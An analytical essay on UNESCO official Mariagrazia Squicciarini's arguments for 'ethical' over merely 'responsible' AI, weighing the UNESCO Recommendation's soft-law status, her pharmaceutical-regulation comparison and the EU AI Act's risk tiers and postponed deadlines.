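# Mariagrazia Squicciarini on ethics and regulation in AI governance

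## Squicciarini, the UNESCO Recommendation and the record of her views

Mariagrazia Squicciarini is an economist who heads the executive office of the Social and Human Sciences Sector at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Her Sector is responsible for the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a set of standards that 193 states adopted in November 2021. In talks and interviews since then, she has argued for governing AI through ethics, human rights and institutions prepared to do so, as well as through law. She speaks as an official of the organisation that promotes the Recommendation, so it helps to know its contents and legal force before considering her arguments.

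### Her career and present post

Squicciarini has a doctorate in economics from the University of Essex. UNESCO's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), the official page for a session she moderated in Geneva, gives the fullest account of her career. She held early posts at Essex, at the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland and at a European Commission research centre in Spain. She then spent more than ten years at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on economic policy. She was a senior economist and head of unit in its Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, working on productivity, intellectual property, global value chains, jobs and skills, and the digital gender divide.

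Her OECD work on AI measured the labour market. In 2021 she published *Demand for AI Skills in Jobs*, with Nachtigall, and *The Human Capital Behind AI*, with Samek and Cammeraat. She reused a chart from each the following year, in a slide deck for a standards meeting (Squicciarini (2022), in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*). The first chart, which she headed with the claim that AI hiring is growing, tracks the share of AI-related jobs by country and year, using online job advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies. The second is a network of the thirty skills that appeared most in American advertisements for AI-related jobs between 2017 and 2019, with lines joining skills whose correlation was above 0.1. She described most of the thirty as "rather 'general'". Many were software tools such as MATLAB, R and SAS, and employers also wanted cognitive and socio-emotional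 skills. This work was not about ethics or law, but it meant that she came to AI governance used to asking what data show about innovation. She still introduces herself to audiences as a microeconomist.

By May 2022 she was Chief of Executive Office at UNESCO. The job is to support the Assistant Director-General, who runs the Sector, and to act as its contact point for the G7 and G20, according to Green Transition Forum's *Dr. Mariagrazia Squicciarini* (2025). AI is one part of a wide portfolio that also includes youth policy, sport and anti-doping, anti-racism, gender and, more recently, neurotechnology. In 2024 she was also acting director.

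She held the same post in June 2026, when a conference programme from Università Roma Tre (2026) listed her as Head of the Executive Office, the latest dated title on record. An April 2026 organisation chart from Japan's education ministry, MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), shows the top job in her Sector as vacant, with the name of Lidia Arthur Brito, who runs another part of UNESCO, in brackets. That spring UNESCO was also recruiting one person to oversee both the natural and the social sciences, according to its vacancy notice *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026). If the two Sectors have since merged, her title may have changed.

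### What the Recommendation contains

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, commissioned the text in November 2019 and adopted it on 23 November 2021. The published version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 numbered paragraphs. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", from research and design through sale and use to dismantling. The drafters chose not to define AI because they thought any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation is addressed mainly to states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but it also includes guidance for companies, universities and individual engineers.

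It starts from four values:

- respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- a flourishing environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles then turn these values into more concrete demands.

| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Use AI only for a legitimate aim, and no more of it than the aim needs; no social scoring or mass surveillance |
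| Safety and security | Prevent unwanted harms and weaknesses open to attack |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Share the benefits widely, keep biased results to a minimum, offer a remedy to people who suffer from them |
| Sustainability | Keep assessing social, cultural, economic and environmental effects |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | Protect personal data throughout the system's life; assess effects on privacy |
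| Human oversight and determination | Keep responsibility with people or legal entities; as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to humans |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI informs a decision about them, and let them ask for the reasons |
| Responsibility and accountability | Make systems auditable and traceable; protect whistle-blowers |
| Awareness and literacy | Teach the public about AI, data and their effect on rights |
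| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Bring affected groups into decisions; use open standards; respect national sovereignty over data |

These can conflict, as UNESCO acknowledges in the text. For instance, explaining how a system works may expose private data or help an attacker. UNESCO's answer is to judge each case separately, which leaves a good deal to the discretion of whoever decides. Any restriction of a human right must still have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

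The longest part of the document covers eleven areas of policy. The first two, ethical impact assessment and ethical governance, concern oversight. The other nine are data; development and international cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; the economy and labour; and health. Some of the requests are quite specific, such as that governments should never give an AI system legal personality and that a human should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

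UNESCO also committed to developing two tools for states that want them. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assesses how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines the likely effects of one AI system on people and their rights.

### What force it has in law

Much of the argument about AI governance is about who can force whom to do what. *Binding regulation*, such as the European Union's AI Act, is law that an authority can enforce against people and companies with penalties. Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told a panel in February 2026 that the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine.

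The Recommendation is *soft law*, meaning a set of agreed standards that states or companies are supposed to follow but face no penalty for ignoring. Its first principle includes a line against social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, but a government that builds such a system faces no fine or court case under the Recommendation.

*Self-regulation* means that companies set their own rules and check their own compliance. At the Munich Security Conference in early 2024, Microsoft and other technology companies signed an accord against the misuse of AI in that year's elections. Microsoft's Ashutosh Chadha described it a few months later in the session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024). The companies wrote the commitments, and no regulator can punish a signatory for breaking them.

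Within UNESCO, the alternative to a recommendation is a convention, which is a treaty. UNESCO's Constitution requires a two-thirds majority of the General Conference for a convention and a simple majority for a recommendation. The larger difference is that a convention is binding in international law on each state that chooses to ratify it. One example is the 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which the preamble of the Recommendation cites. States do not ratify a recommendation, and in the adopting clause of this one the General Conference recommends that they apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislation or other measures their constitutions call for.

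UNESCO members do have some procedural duties. Under Articles IV and VIII of the Constitution, a state must put each new recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and must report to UNESCO on what it has done about it at times set by the General Conference. A state can meet both duties without changing anything at home. The Recommendation's monitoring chapter is weaker still. Under it, states should monitor their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", and they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory.

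Sweata Das (2025), in *UNESCO's Ethical AI Blueprint*, an interview article for the Indian news site Business North East, mistakenly calls the Recommendation "now binding on all 194 member states". (UNESCO had 193 members in 2021; the United States rejoined in 2023.) The words are Das's, outside quotation marks, and Squicciarini makes no such claim in the article. Das also describes UNESCO as a partner to governments "rather than a regulator", which is hard to reconcile with a binding text. The OECD's AI policy database has an entry on the Recommendation under the same title, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also uses the phrase "voluntary implementation". UNESCO is partly responsible for the confusion, because its page for the 2024 Geneva session says that the standard "mandates" that AI developers adhere to ethical principles, although it does not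 bind them.

The label "voluntary" needs qualifying, first because much of the Recommendation restates human rights that already bind states through treaties. A government that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has to respect privacy whether or not it uses AI, and the Recommendation's final provisions leave all such obligations unchanged. The Recommendation also calls in places for binding regulation, including a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessments, "strong enforcement mechanisms" for harm that AI causes, and liability rules where states lack them. Soft law of this kind is meant to lead to hard law at a pace that each state chooses. It is uncertain whether many states will choose to act. An audience member at the Geneva session raised roughly that doubt, asking the panel how effective bodies like UNESCO can be at defining and enforcing ethical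 standards.

### The record of her views

The available evidence of Squicciarini's own views comes from five dated occasions between 2022 and 2026, and the records vary greatly in quality. She tends to speak for her employer, with phrases like "at UNESCO, we believe", so her remarks are often official positions in her own wording and only sometimes views that can be attributed to her alone.

The slides of 25 May 2022 are the only item here that comes directly from Squicciarini. They are safe to quote but offer little quotable text, because she wrote headings and lists with hardly a full sentence. Under "Downsides of self-regulation" she lists human rights violations, privacy, diversity and inclusion, and bias, followed by "and more". The slides don't show how self-regulation leads to any of these, which she presumably explained aloud.

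Her longest connected remarks are in two machine-made transcripts on Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy. The first is of the session on 29 May 2024 at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital technology, and includes her explanation of why UNESCO asks for "ethical" and not only "responsible" AI. The second is of a UNESCO panel on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, where she compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry. Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of the first transcript, which does contain errors. COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, appears as "Commerce", and Squicciarini appears to complain that people treat ethics as "an exposed thought", where she almost certainly said "ex post". She also refers to twelve policy chapters, when there are eleven, and it is impossible to tell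 whether she or the software made that mistake.

The 2026 transcript is no more accurate. It renders the name of her colleague Tawfik Jelassi, an Assistant Director-General, as "ADG jealousy". Digital Watch calls her only "Maria Grazia", but the identification is secure because the speaker has Squicciarini's exact post and calls herself an economist of innovation. Both transcripts are good evidence of the general argument but poor evidence of exact wording. The summaries printed above them are also machine-written and are further removed from what she said. She was the moderator both times, so she spoke in introductions and in links between speakers, and nobody had the job of challenging her claims.

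The interview of 14 May 2025 quotes Squicciarini directly, though the quotations were presumably edited. The prose around them needs checking, as its use of the word "binding" shows. One passage, which begins by saying that coding is not enough and goes on to digital literacy and grit, has a closing quotation mark but no opening one. The passage is probably hers, since it fits her 2021 findings on skills, but Das does not show where her words begin.

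The weakest of the five sources is a blog post about a roundtable that Squicciarini chaired, published by the Rotterdam School of Management on 25 April 2025. Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), a doctoral candidate who took part, never quotes her and seldom separates what she said from what others said or what the blogger thinks. The post describes responsible AI as a matter of "technical considerations", whereas Squicciarini had defined it a year earlier as obedience to local law. Either she had changed her account or Bremmers-Carrasco had heard it differently, so Squicciarini's own recorded words are the better guide. The post is useful support on one point. Bremmers-Carrasco understood from the roundtable that UNESCO can recommend and advocate but "cannot impose strict regulations", and the post appeared three weeks before the article that called the text binding.

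A few other appearances are known only from announcements. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini* advertised her for a panel on generative AI in business on Tuesday 17 September, probably in 2024, when that date fell on a Tuesday. The Green Transition Forum listed her for 2025 as "tbc" (to be confirmed). The Rome programme of 19 June 2026 listed her for opening greetings at a conference on the ethics of AI, but no text of them has been found.

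## Why she asks for "ethical" AI and not only responsible AI

Squicciarini explained why she prefers the word "ethical" at the 2024 UNESCO session in Geneva. Amanda Leal of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had just spoken about "responsible AI frameworks", and Squicciarini said she wanted to challenge the term. She said that being responsible is good but that UNESCO does not think it is enough, and she gave the example of a T-shirt to show why.

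A responsible producer, in Squicciarini's account, abides by "the law that exists in each and every country". Countries have different laws on pollution and the minimum working age, so a producer can go to the country with the most flexible ones and still be responsible. Nobody in Europe would hire a ten-year-old to sew, but many people unknowingly buy T-shirts from places where the law allows it on the reasoning that a child who works at least eats every day. Squicciarini wanted people to stop settling for the "minimum common denominator" and set high standards.

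Her argument for AI has four steps:

1. Being responsible means obeying the law of the country where you operate.
2. Those laws differ, and producers can move to the country with the weakest.
3. AI "knows no boundaries", so a system built under weak law affects people elsewhere.
4. The standard for AI should therefore be the same everywhere, and higher than the lowest legal minimum.

She added that more is at stake than with clothing, because AI already affects what people can access and how they deal with one another.

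She did not give a matching AI case, but suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces also covers job applicants, according to the European Commission's guidelines. In a country without such a law, an employer can reject an applicant based on that score. By Squicciarini's definition, that employer is responsible there but would be irresponsible in the EU. Under an ethical standard in her sense, the verdict should be the same in both places.

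Squicciarini's argument depends largely on a narrow definition of "responsible" that few others share. Leal used the word to cover transparency about training data, outside oversight and a burden of proof on developers. Mary Snapp of Microsoft told UN News (2024) that the staff of the company's Office of Responsible AI include sociologists and humanities scholars. The OECD speaks of "responsible stewardship". UNESCO itself says in the preamble to the Recommendation that the text can guide AI "in a responsible direction". Squicciarini's argument works against the view that legal compliance is enough, but nobody on the Geneva panel was defending that view.

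The technical definition of "responsible" that Bremmers-Carrasco took from the Rotterdam roundtable does not fit the T-shirt argument. If the interview software were accurate and secure, it would presumably count as responsible whatever the local law, and a producer can't pass a technical test by moving abroad.

### Ethics as human rights

In Geneva, Squicciarini said that for UNESCO, "ethical" means something very concrete, namely respecting human rights, human dignity and fundamental freedoms. She repeated the definition at the India summit in 2026, according to Digital Watch's transcript. She keeps it strict because, she argued, once people can answer "my culture says this", anyone who wants to misuse AI can take it to a place that protects those values less.

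She also raised proportionality, a principle she thinks people seldom discuss. Her test is whether a task needs AI at all. Many apps advertise AI, she said, where "a normal algorithm without any learning would do a perfect job". This is a fair reading of the Recommendation, under which people should justify using AI as well as the method they choose. An employer who wanted the interview software would have to explain why it needs to read faces when it could ask every applicant the same questions.

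She also added redress, because any technology can go wrong and people need a way to stop the harm and have it put right. Her examples ranged from a nuisance, being unable to enter her long name on a computer, to patients being told they are not entitled to treatment because a health system's data don't represent people like them. A rejected job applicant would similarly need someone to explain the score and an authority able to overturn the decision. The Recommendation is not binding, so the applicant can get these only through national law or from a willing employer.

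### What the definition adds to human rights law

If ethics means human rights, states already have a duty to uphold it. In the T-shirt example, that duty comes from Article 32 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to set a minimum age for work and protect children from economic exploitation. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so a country that lets a ten-year-old work in a garment factory is almost certainly falling short of a binding standard. The problem is a lack of enforcement, and adding another standard without enforcement wouldn't fix it.

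Still, the Recommendation adds useful detail to human rights law. A general right to privacy, for example, does not settle whether an employer may score a person's face. The Recommendation also includes guidance for companies, whereas human rights treaties bind states. This adds less, since the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights had already asked companies to respect human rights beyond what local law requires. In the preamble, UNESCO presents ethical values as a help in developing policies and laws based on rights. In an earlier draft, UNESCO said more plainly that ethics gives guidance where the law is unclear or does not yet exist.

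Some of Squicciarini's examples don't fit her definition. She worried about schoolchildren generating images for fun without knowing how much energy it takes, and about apps that use AI without needing it. Neither obviously violates human rights. She seems to use "ethical" to mean respect for human rights, plus some care for the environment and some restraint in using AI.

She defended the strict definition when Boris Engelson, a freelance journalist, attacked the idea from the audience. Engelson said he had come to these summits since the first one, twenty years earlier, and that journalists had never agreed on a single point of ethics. He called ethics "a solitary minority position" by nature and argued that once it becomes a norm, it is just careerism or law. He also argued that UNESCO could not say what is right in science, education or culture, and "surely not in ethics".

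With only minutes left, Squicciarini replied that everyone was free to decide what they liked, and that ethics means human rights, dignity and freedoms, "so it's not a philosophical concept". Her answer is reasonable on UNESCO's standing, because governments had agreed on human rights long before and UNESCO did not have to invent them. But she largely conceded Engelson's other point, because he calls a set of agreed norms law, and she didn't explain why it should have another name.

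Applying these norms also seems to require philosophy. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti gives the example of surveillance. People may object to it because it stunts self-development, causes harms such as discrimination, or denies people equal respect, and each objection leads to a different policy. The interview software raises the same problem. Someone worried about discrimination could appeal to Squicciarini's definition and accept the software once it worked equally well on all faces, while someone who thinks it insults applicants' dignity could appeal to the same definition to call for a ban.

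### Whether a soft standard stops producers from moving

The scholarly version of the T-shirt argument is "ethics dumping", a term the European Commission coined in 2013 for exporting unethical research to countries with weaker rules. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, applied it to digital technology. In his example, a company trains a face recognition system outside the EU, using people's data in a way that EU data protection law would forbid. It then brings the finished system into the EU and uses it there without penalty. Floridi thinks the import is harder to police than the export, because by then nothing looks wrong. Squicciarini's shopper, who buys the T-shirt without knowing who sewed it, is in much the same position.

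It is unclear how often AI companies do this. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of policies in several countries and regions, raises "jurisdiction shopping" only as a question. Floridi's closest real example is self-driving cars. He thought research happened mostly in the United States because the country had not signed a 1968 treaty requiring a driver to be in control. But many of the leading developers were American, so they had not relocated. Squicciarini's premise is plausible, but her evidence comes from the clothing industry.

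If she is right that producers move to escape laws, those producers have little reason to obey a standard that carries no penalty. The Recommendation could affect them only indirectly, for instance if the new host country copied the standard into law or if customers refused to buy. Floridi favours certification that buyers could rely on, and certifiers need a shared standard. He also argues that one public standard makes it easier to spot companies that pick principles to fit what they already do. He was writing about EU guidelines, but a text that 193 states adopted could serve the same purpose more widely.

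Binding regulation can also apply to producers who move abroad, since a government can control what companies sell and use on its territory. The EU can keep the interview software out of European offices even if its developer is abroad, but it can do much less for applicants in other countries. Those applicants have the most to gain from a global standard, but they depend on governments that are free to ignore it.

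### One standard and many cultures

At the India summit, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, asked whether everyone on the planet could align to the same ethical values. She answered no and said that there will always be good and bad actors, so people should focus on human accountability and stop attaching the label of ethics to technology.

Squicciarini did not respond to this directly. Later, after Benifei listed the uses of AI that the EU prohibits, she said that people might be unable to decide what technology should do for them but could still agree on what they do not want it to do. This aim is more modest than shared values and easier to defend, because societies with very different ideas of a good life might all reject some uses of AI. But agreement on prohibitions is not guaranteed. Her T-shirt example includes a defence of child labour, and the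 EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is not a worldwide rule.

She also does not want AI to be culturally uniform. In Geneva she complained that the people who program AI are mainly white men working in English, and she mentioned a UNESCO programme to increase the use of Arabic. She argued that people who speak different languages approach problems differently and get better results by checking one another's work. Bremmers-Carrasco similarly writes of innovation grounded in "local values and priorities, as well as global human rights". Together, these views suggest that culture may influence what people build and how, but must not reduce anyone's protection below a common minimum.

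The floor works well for clear violations. It would rule out an employer using software to screen out married women because custom expects them to stay at home. It works less well when people disagree about what a right requires, for example about how much privacy an applicant should expect in an interview. Some local interpretation is unavoidable, and a government could use it to bring back the exemption that Squicciarini wants to exclude. The Recommendation has no court to decide whether a government is interpreting a right honestly or evading it.

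### Knowing how to be ethical

Fadi Daou, who runs Globethics, an international organisation that promotes ethical leadership, agreed with Squicciarini that the standard should be higher. He told the Geneva panel that some of the worst recent damage to the environment was entirely legal. But he doubted that people could meet a higher standard. Companies and governments know how to comply with the law because they have rules and mechanisms for it, whereas "almost nobody knows how to be ethical" in making technology or policy.

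Daou also questioned whether they wanted to. Companies pursue profit, and senior policymakers he had met in the United States and China wanted to protect their own citizens from foreign AI while keeping their own companies dominant, even if those companies harmed people elsewhere. If he is right, a universal standard has another problem, because the governments that would have to enforce it care mostly about harm at home.

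Squicciarini answered "Absolutely", took up Daou's closing remarks about access to AI, and moved on to the year's elections without replying to his main point. She had come closest to answering it earlier in the session, when she said that UNESCO was adapting the EIA for companies with the help of a business council that included Microsoft, Telefónica, LG and Mastercard. If it works, the adapted EIA would be the kind of procedure Daou thought was missing.

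*Ethics as a service* (2021) found that almost all existing tools for turning AI principles into practice were either too flexible, which left room for superficial compliance, or too strict to fit the context. The paper predates UNESCO's EIA and so did not assess it, but the finding suggests that designing such a tool is difficult. The difficulty remained in 2026, when Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethical use at the software company Salesforce, told the India panel that customers still asked which part of AI ethics was their job and which was the company's, and that the answers were not yet mature.

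### Ethics washing

Critics use the term *ethics washing* for ethical language that improves a company's image without changing its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as ethics turned into "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". A related worry is that ethics displaces law. Ben Wagner, quoted in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021), warned in 2018 that ethics might "provide an easy alternative to government regulation". Floridi calls it "ethics lobbying" when companies promote voluntary principles to delay or weaken legislation.

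Squicciarini criticised self-regulation in her 2022 slides and wrote there that the Recommendation goes into detail on "necessary regulations to ensure the rule of law", so she is not an obvious target of this criticism. The risk is more that companies use UNESCO's reputation to improve their own. Microsoft had signed a UNESCO agreement on ethical AI and was co-leading the business council when an audience member in Geneva asked how anyone could rely on the company if it was about to release VASA-1, a system that makes a realistic talking video from a single photograph and a clip of speech. (Microsoft's researchers had said that they had no plans to release it.) Squicciarini passed the question to Microsoft's Ashutosh Chadha, who promised guardrails but admitted that they might not work at first.

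Some human rights experts have concluded that ethics is the wrong tool. Philip Alston joked in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics", and Paul Nemitz has argued that people must separate the AI problems they can safely leave to ethics from those that need enforceable, democratic rules. In the best reply to this view, Bietti agrees that corporate ethics is mostly inadequate, but she thinks it is a mistake to set ethics against law, because lawmakers make moral choices whenever they write or interpret a rule. In her view, anyone who takes ethics seriously will conclude that AI needs "effective laws and robust external checks".

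This reply fits Squicciarini's view of ethics, which consists of rights that states have a duty to protect. It also turns the T-shirt argument into a case for stronger law in the countries where producers go. She could accept that without contradicting her slides, but in Geneva she did not say which parts of the ethical standard she wanted governments to make binding.

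## Regulation, innovation and the EU AI Act

Squicciarini seems to see law as one necessary tool among several, alongside things like training and public awareness. She does not offer ethics as a substitute for law, as her 2022 slides on self-regulation already suggested. In May 2025 she told Das that policymakers must not let innovation get ahead of "the ethical and legal frameworks intended to govern it". At the India summit in February 2026 she said that people talk a lot about regulation, but that "regulations are part of the policy framework" a government could put in place.

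### Ethics by design

*Ethics by design* means building ethical requirements into an AI system from the start instead of checking it after release. Squicciarini gave a practical reason for it at UNESCO's Geneva session in 2024. A large company may have hundreds of products containing AI, some in development and some already in use, so "the typical check afterwards won't work", especially once the products are on the market.

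Squicciarini's call for redress implies that she also wants checks after release. If a company trains CV-sorting software on records of its past hires, who were mostly men, the designers could find the bias in the data before anyone applies for a job. After release, the bias would show up only as a pattern across thousands of rejections, which no single applicant can see. But other faults appear only in use, for instance when an employer applies the software to a kind of job that nobody tested it on.

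On the India panel, Debjani Ghosh described how this could work. Developers would need approval against set standards at every stage and then test the product's impact in a sandbox, a controlled trial. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, argued for acting early by pointing to social media. Europe let it spread without regulation, he said, and is only now discussing limits for minors and labels for deepfakes, when some of the consequences are "unmodifiable".

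This leaves open who checks the designers. If the company checks them voluntarily, ethics by design is a form of self-regulation, which Squicciarini criticises, but if the law requires the check before sale, it is binding regulation.

### Whether innovation conflicts with ethics or with regulation

Squicciarini opened by challenging the phrase "Balancing Innovation and Ethics" in the India panel's title because it implies a trade-off. She said UNESCO's position "has been very clear" that constraints and frameworks do not hinder innovation, although people sometimes say they do.

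Her colleague Tawfik Jelassi agreed that innovation and ethics reinforce each other. But he saw a conflict "more between innovation and regulation", because creative people need freedom and "you should not tie their hands". He had chaired the board of a telecom operator and accepted that regulation was essential there to protect customers' data, but he did not want regulation that hinders innovation.

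Digital Watch's machine-written summary reports this as a conclusion of the panel, but the transcript shows that it was Jelassi's view. It does not fit Squicciarini's, since she had just used a heavily regulated industry as evidence that rules do no harm. She thanked him and moved on. Two senior UNESCO officials therefore gave different answers within minutes, on a point where she had said the organisation was clear. The Recommendation does not resolve the difference. In its preamble, UNESCO says that addressing ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development", which sets an aim for governments without showing that they can achieve it.

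The panel's main argument for compatibility, made by both Jelassi and Benifei, was that people are more willing to adopt AI they trust, so ethical systems should spread further. Paula Goldman of Salesforce added that inclusive products work better. Her company's voice software has to understand many accents, including those of deaf speakers, and designing for them makes it more accurate. Squicciarini welcomed this as an answer to the "legend" that inclusion is costly, and said that the result is "a superior product".

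This works when the people at risk are also the customers. People will stop using speech recognition software that doesn't work for their accent. But the customers for CV-sorting software are employers, and an employer may be satisfied with a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, because it never finds out how they would have done in the job. The developer therefore has little commercial reason to fix the problem.

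### The pharmaceutical comparison

Squicciarini drew her own evidence from the pharmaceutical industry. She said she had "never seen one single study" able to prove that regulation had hindered the industry's innovativeness, productivity or earnings, though she added that this might be her ignorance. Bremmers-Carrasco had made the same comparison more flatly ten months earlier, in the Rotterdam blog post, without saying whether the idea came from Squicciarini.

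The economist Sam Peltzman argued the opposite in a famous 1973 study of US drug regulation. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, in addition to the existing requirement to show that it was safe. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Peltzman weighed what consumers gained from fewer ineffective drugs against what they lost when effective ones never reached the market.

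Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single chemical not previously sold as a medicine. Companies introduced about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, a fall of roughly 60%. Based on the pattern before 1962, he predicted that no such fall would have happened without the law. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

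An obvious weakness is that other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and chemists may already have found the easiest drugs. Later economists therefore compared the United States with Britain, where companies worked with the same science but were not subject to the American law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. This suggests the law explains a substantial part of the American decline, but not the whole decline, which Peltzman had attributed to it.

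British patients also got many new drugs years before Americans did, a gap William Wardell called the "drug lag" in 1974, according to the essay *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*. This is awkward for Squicciarini, because Britain's system for reviewing drug safety was voluntary until 1971. The softer system was faster, but it also let through some harmful drugs that Americans never got, such as practolol, a heart medicine that damaged some patients' eyes.

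More recent work suggests that the effect of regulation on innovation depends on the rule. *Peltzman Revisited* looks at the easing of American restrictions on generic drugs, the cheaper copies that companies can sell once a patent no longer protects the original. Easing the rules discouraged innovation, presumably because developers of new drugs could expect less profit, but consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost.

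Some regulation is also designed to encourage new drugs. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had used a special designation, such as the one for rare diseases, or a faster review route. It concluded that four decades of legislation had helped increase approvals. This partly supports Squicciarini, but several of those routes speed up review or accept earlier evidence, as someone persuaded by Peltzman would recommend. *Need for NAMs*, a review of failures in drug development, also reports an argument that strict requirements make companies choose more carefully which drugs to test.

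Squicciarini is right only if "prove" means meeting a very high standard of evidence, because there is good evidence that one major drug law reduced innovation. She could defend a weaker claim, that the drug industry has remained inventive and profitable under strict rules and that some delay is worth accepting to keep dangerous drugs away from patients. But this would concede that there can be a trade-off between regulation and innovation, which she set out to deny.

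The comparison with drug regulation, even if it holds, supports binding law. A drug company must by law get a regulator's approval before it sells a drug. The equivalent for AI would be a licence for each product. Nothing in the record shows Squicciarini asking for that, and a voluntary text like the Recommendation is very different from a licensing requirement.

Evidence from digital markets also counts against the claim that regulation does no harm. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the start of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. They found in 2022 that the law had led about a third of available apps to leave and had halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps presumably depended on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop, so their loss was partly intended. But apps that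 people would have valued probably disappeared too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, including many based elsewhere. It regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, and the rules for each start at different times.

| Risk level | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
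|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; "nudification" apps | Banned | February 2025; December 2026 for nudification apps |
| High, by use | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans | Risk management, data governance and human oversight, among other duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High, in regulated products | Safety components in surgical robots | Largely the same duties | 2 August 2028 |
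| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark the content | 2 August 2026, with some existing generators given until December |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties | – |

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, started to apply in August 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

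For high-risk systems, the Act makes much of ethics by design a legal duty. The developer of CV-sorting software will have to examine the training data and make human oversight possible before selling the software. But in most cases, including this one, the developer will assess its own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the product first. The Act is therefore much less strict than the drug laws Squicciarini used as her example.

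The new ban on nudification apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, shows how a law can require good design. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added the ban, which covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Lawmakers added the ban only after these apps had become widespread, which illustrates Benifei's worry about acting late.

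The same law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules for uses such as CV sorting, which had been due in August 2026, will now start in December 2027, but that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. One reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

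Some critics think the delay fixes little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that with the Omnibus "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Mills reports that the Commission estimates the added cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That could be a noticeable expense for a start-up with several products, though hardly for a large company.

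Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, shares this concern. In Brighteye Ventures' interview *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he says that the uniform approach favours large, well-resourced companies. He also recalls that the drafters discussed only in passing whether companies might relocate to avoid the law, because the dominant view was that people would be more likely to adopt trustworthy AI. Squicciarini's T-shirt argument centres on the danger of relocation.

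### What she has said about the Act

No public statement by Squicciarini on whether the AI Act is a good law has been found. The nearest thing is an exchange with Benifei in India, in which she described European regulation as risk-based and asked him what the logic was and how it related to human oversight and redress.

Benifei answered that lawmakers had identified areas where AI needs supervision, such as employment, healthcare and the courts, and wanted good training data, cybersecurity and human control there. They had also decided to keep some uses out of society, and he didn't think that should be "a taboo". Squicciarini called this "a very important point" and spoke of agreeing on "unacceptable uses". That sounds like support for prohibitions, but she did not go through the EU's list or comment on the rest of the Act.

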